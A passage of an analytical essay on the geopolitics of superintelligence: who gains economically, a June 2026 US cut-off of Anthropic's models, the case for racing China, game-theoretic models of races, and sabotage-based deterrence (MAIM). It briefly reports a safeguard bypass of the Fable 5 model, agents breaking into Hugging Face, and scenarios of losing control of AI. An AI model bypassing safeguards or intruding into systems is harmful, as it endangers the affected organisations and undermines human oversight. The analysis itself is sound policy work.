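He estimates that innovators start with about 7 percent of the value of an innovation, and that competition then reduces their profits by about 20 percent a year. An innovation that saves $100 a year forever would earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and so on. If money loses 10 percent of its value for each year of waiting, the savings are worth $1,000 today and the inventor's profits are worth $25.

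If AI followed this pattern, a country with no frontier companies could still get most of the value, as long as it could buy what foreign ones sold. It might not even need to buy the AI itself. If a superintelligence designed a cancer drug, for example, its owner would have good commercial reasons to sell the drug everywhere.

But Nordhaus studied ordinary innovations in an economy where competitors could usually imitate them eventually. Imitation kept the innovators' share low, and a government that stopped foreigners from copying its AI would interfere with that process. Even at 2.2 percent, the innovators' share of Russell's $13,500 trillion would be nearly $300 trillion, or about four times the yearly world output he started from. Most of it might go to a few companies in one or two countries, and those countries could then be far richer than any rival even though the companies' customers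 had received 98 percent of the value.

A country can also lose from AI that its own businesses choose to buy. Suppose they replace workers who earn $100 billion a year with foreign AI that does the same work for $30 billion. The businesses save $70 billion and the workers lose $100 billion, so the country gains only if the displaced workers go on to earn more than $30 billion elsewhere. If the supplier had no competitors and charged $95 billion, the workers would have to earn more than $95 billion. A country that imports AI therefore has a strong interest in competition among the companies that sell it.

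AI can harm countries that haven't bought it. For example, criminals could use AI to break into a hospital's computers in a country that has no comparable AI to defend them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes foreign governments as afraid of missing the benefits of advanced AI while still suffering the worst of its harms. Their fear grew in June 2026, when the United States cut them off from the most capable models on the market.

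### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find weaknesses in computer systems before attackers did. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reported that before the cut-off Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that ran power, water and healthcare systems.

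Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the American government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

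The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the trick was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and objected that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If that is right, the order took a useful tool away from allies while China kept the ability that had caused the alarm. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted the order lifted.

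The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access, which suggests that the department lacked it. One rule cited in the order concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

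The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French town of Évian three days after the order. Britain asked for an exemption, but *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington gave the request "zero chance". Other leaders and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. President Macron of France said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

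Other Europeans drew broader conclusions. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders also called for national AI models, though he first said he wanted Fable 5 back. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that researchers disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, wanted a joint European effort like the one that produced Airbus. Paul Röttger, at Oxford, doubted that Europe could compete with models like Mythos and thought it should secure access by contract.

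Washington relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a request that the company chose to follow. OpenAI added that such arrangements shouldn't become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad.

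The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The company was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended too.

Allies soon had new reasons to worry. No organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the company released it on 1 September, according to a letter from the director of Britain's AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share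 new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. However, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

### How long exclusion could last

The June order showed that a government can cut the rest of the world off from a frontier model within hours, even on doubtful legal grounds and against the developer's wishes.

The order is much weaker evidence that exclusion could last or do serious harm. It was in force for 18 days, and foreigners could still use the next best American models. They lost only the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Open-weight models trail the leaders by several months, so a longer ban would have hurt more, but only until the alternatives caught up with Fable 5.

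Superintelligence could make the premium far larger. Winter-Levy calls one possible future "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the leading companies learn to protect their methods from copying. Washington could then restrict the best systems, and would have a reason to, since their military uses would go well beyond those of Mythos. If cheap models instead stayed nearly as good as the best, a ban would cost American companies sales and achieve little.

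The American government acted because it feared hacking, and nothing in the public record suggests that it wanted to keep foreigners poor. A state has much more to gain from withholding a weapon than from withholding a medicine, which it could sell. But dangerous and useful abilities usually come in the same model, so controls on the dangerous ones can take ordinary benefits away from foreigners even when nobody intends it. The customer that sued over the order, for example, was a legal technology company that presumably had not been using Fable for attacks.

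Suppose a state spends $100 billion on AI and gains $300 billion from it, and a rival then copies the work for almost nothing. The state is still $200 billion better off, minus any sales it loses to the rival. The theft makes the spending a mistake only if the rival's copy does more than $200 billion of harm, for instance by helping it build weapons, so the fear of theft is a version of the fear of a rival's power. A government that takes this fear seriously will want secrecy, background checks and limits on foreign users. These measures restrict allies as well as thieves, and may restrict allies more because they obey the rules.

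### Who "the country" is

Saying that America or China will benefit assumes that each country has a single interest. In June the American government took a product away from American customers over an American company's objections, so American interests conflicted even in that small case. A company's profits go to its shareholders, some of them foreign, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Other Americans would benefit from a company's success through taxes, lower prices and new jobs. Foreigners would also benefit from the lower prices if they could buy the product.

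A ruling group might share even less of the benefit. Governments have usually needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives the people some bargaining power. A group that controlled superintelligence and enough robots would need them much less. Its citizens could end up worse off than those of a country that had lost the race but still had elections and an ordinary economy. This shouldn't reassure rival governments much, because a regime that no longer needed its people's consent might be more dangerous to its neighbours.

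In his essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson points out that the people of a country that has fallen far behind could still be rich. In an example where the leader starts with 60 percent of world output, everyone else's output nearly triples in 33 years without any trade with the leader, though their share falls to 2 percent.

Whether they could keep that wealth depends on how much a war would destroy, as it did for A and B. By then the leader produces about fifty times as much as everyone else combined, so conquering them would add only about 2 percent to its output. Even a certain victory would leave the leader poorer if the fighting destroyed more than that. But the leader might want their land or their obedience more than their output, and a war against opponents that weak might destroy very little.

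## The advice to build it first

A government that fears what a rival would do with superintelligence may conclude that it has to build superintelligence first. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The first state to have it gains a decisive advantage.
3. The rival is racing to build it.
4. The winner can control what it builds.
5. Our victory would be better than theirs.

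The best-known versions of this advice are American and treat China as the rival. A Chinese strategist could accept the first four premises and reverse the fifth, which would help make the third premise true for the Americans.

Some advocates also want a lead for safety. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superhuman systems to be so hard to control that their developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could do either and stay ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short. The leader could then offer other states the peaceful uses of the technology in return for giving up the dangerous ones, as the United States did with nuclear power. This is a serious answer to people who think the danger of losing control is always a reason to go slowly, but it works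 only if the leader is willing to give up part of its lead.

### What the advocates want governments to do

Aschenbrenner wants American AI companies to lock down their research immediately, because he thinks China could otherwise steal the key ideas or even a finished model. He also expects the government to take over. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises his forecast that a shocking demonstration, attack or accident will alarm the security agencies, and that proposals that now seem outrageous, even nationalising the research, will reach the president.

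The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. Private companies would still do the work, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project is mostly about money and urgency.

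The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, proposes several "moonshots" at once in its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. According to the memo, AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country can try different approaches in parallel. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general, where the army's engineers could build quickly and the government would have direct access. A steering committee of scientists would spend six months planning the programmes, on the model of the committee that started American work on radar and the atomic bomb. A national infrastructure bank would lend to the builders. The plan also includes some sabotage, as the National Security Council would prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying hostile AGI systems. The memo leaves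 open whether the government should nationalise anything.

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a national project could work, interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, laboratory researchers and data centre builders. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. Data centres depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage devices, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. American agencies can't legally spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does. In their worst case, China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly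 sabotages the company, and completes the work in China.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and Harris and Harris have redacted parts of the report. The public cases they cite include a Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms and hackers who stole a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These cases show that Chinese spies target American technology companies and sometimes succeed, but they are too little evidence for "almost certainly" or "every laboratory." Still, even a one-in-three chance that a rival can copy the work would be a good reason to fix security before spending a trillion dollars. Harris and Harris say much the same when they write that America has no lead to lose until it secures the laboratories.

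They want a new, secure one-gigawatt data centre, a counterintelligence operation that disrupts rival projects, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use superintelligence alone. They also want a way to pass its benefits on to ordinary Americans.

The plan has two problems that better engineering won't solve. The first is that secure buildings and supply chains take years, so they may not be ready in time if the first premise is right about how near superintelligence is. If there is enough time to prepare them, there is less need to hurry. The second is that a large fraction of researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom Harris and Harris treat as a security risk. Excluding them would slow the project and might lead some of the best to work for the rival.

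### Whether China is racing

The advocates disagree on whether the race has begun. In 2024, Aschenbrenner described what China would do once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, so his third premise was a forecast. Less than a year later, Harris and Harris wrote that the race was already on. Their main evidence is that China had announced infrastructure investment worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for Chinese prices. They say this "could be viewed" as the start of a national strategy for superintelligence, but China could also be building data centres without such a strategy.

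SCSP names two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Both do want to build AGI, but the memo gives no budget, stock of chips or deadline for either. SCSP also complains that the United States has no national AGI programme, then describes a $2 billion effort by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a crucial stepping stone towards AGI. An adviser to the Chinese government could cite that effort to argue that the United States was racing to build AGI.

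Official Chinese targets are mostly about using AI. The 2017 plan does not make superintelligence a goal, and the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 call for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets suggest a government that expects to gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from building a single decisive machine.

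Some specialists read the same policies differently. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that the city of Wuhan was trying another route to AGI by building AI into industry, commerce and public administration, where it could learn from the real world. Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Alibaba's goal was superintelligence.

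The best Chinese models trail the American ones by months, so Chinese companies are certainly competing, but there is much less public evidence that the Chinese state is running a crash programme. This matters because an American crash programme might provoke a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates have given Beijing good reason to worry. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

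The advocates can reply that proof of a Chinese programme might come too late, because China can build quickly once it decides to. Aschenbrenner estimates that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks power will limit the largest clusters more than chips will. This is a good argument for being able to respond fast and for securing the laboratories now, but a weaker one for starting the race. Securing the laboratories would be worthwhile whether or not China is racing.

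### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if its advocates' main assumptions are true. They assume, without defending either point, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should fear a race, because it could lead to war, loss of control of the AI and damage to democracy.

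If an American superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It could launch cyberattacks or bomb data centres and chip factories. Any attack might lead to nuclear war, but a limited one could look better to Beijing than being permanently at America's mercy. China could also try to steal the technology, in which case the American project would help China to keep up, unless the theft failed and left China with more reason to attack.

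Katzke and Futerman see three ways out for the United States, none of them attractive. China might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and the United States doesn't need to beat it. The United States might hide its progress, but gigantic data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can win, but then the race is close and neither country has time for safety.

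They don't estimate the risk of losing control, but they give reasons why it should be higher in the world the advocates describe than in others. A machine that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its owner's. And if AI improved slowly, rivals would copy it or intervene before anyone gained a decisive advantage, so the advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave the least time to find out whether old methods of control still work. The second premise of the argument for racing therefore makes the fourth less likely. Anyone who estimates the probability of each of the five premises separately and multiplies the results will miss this and be too confident.

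The fifth premise has a similar problem. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Racing makes this worse because a project that has to be fast and secret can't involve Congress or the public much. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the American constitution, but they designed it to stop anyone from holding this much power.

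An advocate could escape much of the trap by making the weaker claim that superintelligence would bring only a large military advantage. If that were true, China would have less reason to risk a war over it, and a loss of control would be less likely to be fatal, but there would also be less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman do not object to keeping a general technological lead over China, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

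Superintelligence was easier to distinguish from ordinary AI in 2024. An agreement to give it up would be easier to verify if, as some expect, a superintelligence project were separate from the civilian economy and easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. But the companies closest to superintelligence are trying to reach it by improving the models they already sell to the public, in the same data centres. A government that wanted to give up superintelligence and keep its lead in AI would have to define the point at which an improved model became forbidden.

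### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Even if a race is bad for everybody, states may be unable to avoid it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may leave to chase a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

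As a made-up example, suppose winning is worth 100 to each state, losing is worth 20, and a catastrophe that destroys both is worth 0. If they avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning whether they race or agree to go slowly, so that outcome is worth 60 to each on average. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, and each expects 0.7 × 60 = 42. If they agree to go slowly, the risk falls to 10 percent, and each expects 0.9 × 60 = 54.

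If one side breaks the agreement and races alone, it wins unless it causes a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore 100 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is its risk of causing one. This is more than 54 only if *r* is below 46 percent. The last column of the table shows how sure a state must be that the other will keep the agreement before it does better by keeping it too.

| Lone racer's risk | Lone racer expects | State that held back expects | Type of game | Trust needed |
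|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 14 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | Stag hunt | 89% |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | Stag hunt | 53% |

Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs favor cooperation much more. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They conclude that verification need not be close to perfect. That follows from their payoffs but not from stag hunts in general, since in the second row of the table, a state that is 85 percent sure the other will hold back should still race.

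A lone racer can also take its time, so its risk might be well under the 30 percent of a two-sided race. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's best answer is the danger of war. If a lone racer with a 30 percent risk also faces a 23 percent chance that its rival finds out and starts a war as bad as a catastrophe, its expected value falls from 70 to just under 54, and the agreement becomes the better choice. Even without a war, a 58 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating if the other side would find out early enough to join the race on equal terms.

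The value a state places on losing the race matters just as much. If living under the rival's superintelligence is worth 60 instead of 20, an agreement is worth 72, more than the 70 a state gets by racing alone at 30 percent risk. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any change in the technology. Two Americans can therefore agree about every risk and still disagree about whether to trust a treaty, if one thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but bearable and the other thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction.

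Katzke and Futerman show how a rational state could decide to build superintelligence even when it fears catastrophe. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. It would then choose to build. They treat this as a problem that mutual restraint can solve, since both states would prefer that neither built it. But one state might not share that preference. If Chinese leaders put the risk of losing control at 2 percent and American leaders put it at 40 percent, China could be in a prisoner's dilemma while America is in a stag hunt, and American restraint would be a mistake.

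Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government worried enough about AI to sign one would also understand what it could gain by breaking it, and that an intelligence explosion would let a cheater finish before anyone could respond. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from China's diplomatic record. It rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", the highest rating it gives any of the four areas it studied, and recommends decisive technical superiority instead. It also warns that near-equality with an uncooperative China would lead to a race to the bottom. But this doesn't answer Katzke and Futerman's point about war, because a lead big enough to end that race might also be big enough to provoke an attack.

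### How competition affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety teams would choose in a race to build AI. Each team has some level of skill and decides how many precautions to take, from none (0) to full safety (1). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. If the winner took precautions of 0.7, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

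When every team knows the others' skills, the leader chooses precautions equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second-place team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and would think this worth the risk. With *e* at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes only a fifth of the full precautions, and the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a big lead increases safety.

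The chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table shows this chance when *e* is 1, so that losing is as bad as a catastrophe, and when each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own skill | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's skill | 30% | 54% |

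Extra teams make things worse because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. More surprisingly, information makes things worse too. A team that knows it is behind cuts its precautions, which puts pressure on the teams just ahead of it. (If skills vary less and the teams mind losing less, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill.)

Merging five American companies into one project could therefore make a race safer, which is a better argument for nationalisation than most of its advocates give. Starting a government project alongside the companies would add another team, which could make the race more dangerous. Hostile rhetoric also appears dangerous in itself, because halving *e* in the model cuts the risks in the last row to 16 and 33 percent. Spying gives each side the kind of knowledge that leads teams in a close race to take more risks, though this objection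 would not apply to inspections that could confirm nobody was racing.

The model leaves out war, theft and treaties, and treats skill as random. It is better at showing whether each change raises or lowers the risk than at predicting how large the risk would be.

### What Washington has done

The American government has adopted the advocates' aim of being first but has not started the national project they recommend. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission of November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a plan to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one research system. ExecutiveGov reported that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, compared it to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to use AI to speed up science, and superintelligence is not among its stated goals.

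President Trump has mostly left private companies to build superintelligence. His June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In September he promised the United Nations that he would encourage the technology and not rein it in, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). A few months earlier, however, his own government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models.

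On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) lists the companies' commitments: controls that track what their AI can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

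Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company agreed to have its internal team and auditor in place by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a sensible priority after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But the accord has no known penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies are still racing each other.

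The Super Intelligence Force is a committee, not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that its leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that it will review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents.

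A second task force, at the Justice Department, is more relevant to Harris and Harris's concerns. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits, including cases against foreign states that misuse American AI. Prosecutors can punish theft, but they can't replace the Chinese parts in data centres or make laboratories more secure.

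The Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and Engadget expects them to investigate the AI companies (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, explained the government's reasoning to the Wall Street Journal. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in remarks reprinted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), adding that being first would make it easier to deal with the other risks. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead improves safety. But Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that America could slow down at the critical moment. Trump argues that slowing down would help Chinese firms, and he has said he doesn't want to govern AI with Xi Jinping, although the two governments have agreed to hold talks. If Washington treats every delay as helping China, a two-year lead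 will give it no more time for safety than a two-month lead would.

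## The advice to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race to superintelligence can try to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman give this danger as one reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on it, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, to deter them all from trying.

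The idea of threatening data centres slightly predates MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, mentions this proposal. MAIM is less restrictive, since it would let states keep building AI as long as none tried to dominate the others.

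### What the strategy asks of governments

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. The rival could dominate everyone else if it controls the AI, and if it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including the rival's allies. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, asks American readers to imagine the positions reversed, with Beijing ahead and close to an AI that could improve itself.

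The threatened sabotage escalates in steps. States begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives a rival the chance to back down, which may make the harsher ones unnecessary.

MAIM is both a description of the present and a recommendation, and someone could accept the description but reject the recommendation. Frontier AI depends on enormous, hot data centres that are hard to hide or bury, on laboratories with weak security, and on a fragile supply of chips. A great power could therefore already disrupt a rival's project, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to do so if it felt threatened enough. To make this situation safer, they recommend that governments tell each other what they won't tolerate, agree on the steps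 of the escalation ladder, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding the trained parameters of powerful models and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness means staying strong in the kinds of AI that MAIM permits, for example by making chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan and by securing the supply of military drones.

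Nonproliferation and deterrence place conflicting demands on a laboratory's security. The laboratory has to keep out criminals but let foreign spies see enough for a rival to know what it is doing. Few organisations could achieve that balance deliberately. Harris and Harris want to keep Chinese spies out of the laboratories altogether, which under MAIM could look to China like preparation for a bid for dominance.

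### Why a promise to behave may not prevent an attack

War is destructive, so there is usually a peaceful deal both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explained that they may still fight when one state is about to become much stronger, because that state can't bind itself to keep the deal once it has. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power leads to war when the rising state can't concede enough beforehand to persuade its rival not to attack.

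Suppose states A and B share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, a total of 100. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. They are evenly matched, so A can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. Next year B will have superintelligence, and A's chance of winning will drop to 5 percent. A would then lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain, so B could take everything. B can give A at most this year's 10 before then, so A does better by attacking now.

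Both would prefer a deal that gave A 45 and B 55. B might sincerely offer it, but A would have to wait for most of its share until B was strong enough to refuse. More generally, A attacks if

value of fighting now > everything B can hand over before the shift + value of A's position afterwards

A slower change would be much safer. If A's chance of winning fell by only five percentage points a year, fighting next year would be worth 0.45 × 90 − 10 = 30.5. A would lose 9.5 by waiting, which B could barely cover from this year's 10. An intelligence explosion is dangerous in this model because it leaves no time for B to compensate A in this way.

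Nuclear weapons make open war less attractive. If war did 45 worth of damage to A instead of 10, A would expect only 5 from fighting and would accept its decline. But A could also try sabotage, which might stop the shift without a war. Suppose sabotage would preserve A's half share, worth 50, unless it led to a nuclear war, worth 0. If A otherwise expects only 10, sabotage is the better choice at any risk of nuclear war below 80 percent. If A expects to keep 40 under a dominant B, the limit falls to 20 percent. A leading state would therefore greatly reduce the danger if it could make second place bearable for its rival.

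It is hard to see how the United States could believably promise not to overthrow China's government. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it could publish a rule forbidding its AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the AI block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. China would still have to trust that the published rule was the real one. Delaney also points out that a state able to defeat China might choose not to, because it would lose trade and might lose a few cities. That restraint would be more reassuring than a promise because it depends on American interests, but those interests could change as American power grew.

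### How MAIM compares with nuclear deterrence

Deterrence works if the other side believes that crossing a line will leave it worse off than holding back. The table compares five conditions for this.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can see the forbidden act | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Satellites can see data centres but not what their software can do |
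| Both sides know where the line is | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI may take over AI research by degrees |
| The defender can carry out the threat | A few surviving warheads would be enough | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| The threat is credible | A state under nuclear attack has little left to lose | The saboteur has to act first and may face retaliation |
| Restraint is rewarded | A state that doesn't attack keeps its cities | A state that stops loses its project, and its rival may continue |

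Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, make a similar comparison and conclude that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that MAIM was never meant to work the same way. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say it has to last only some years, until states can set up something more stable.

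The reply makes a fair point, since a deterrent can be useful without resembling nuclear deterrence. But Iran is a poor precedent for the hardest part of MAIM, because it had no nuclear weapons and couldn't threaten to destroy American cities in return. China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities.

### Seeing the project and recognising the line

Large data centres are hard to hide, but Wildeford and Delaney expect this to change if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection would take a lot of time and money, which would slow the project down. They are probably right for now, but their reply would be much weaker if training became easy to disperse.

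Rivals can see a data center, but it is harder for them to know what happens inside. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and run automated research the next. According to MIRI, even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and better tools can make a model more capable after training ends. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it.

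Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja agree that bad information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. This only partly answers the objection, because although states would misread each other without MAIM, a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

They would rely on inspections to improve the information. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to get states to accept inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could provide the information instead. If Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every American laboratory, China can already see a good deal of what they are doing. There is no comparable public evidence of how much the United States can see in China.

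The line that is supposed to trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no people involved. Critics reply that a state could approach this line gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. It could hand over a little more of the research to AIs each month, with no step big enough to justify an attack.

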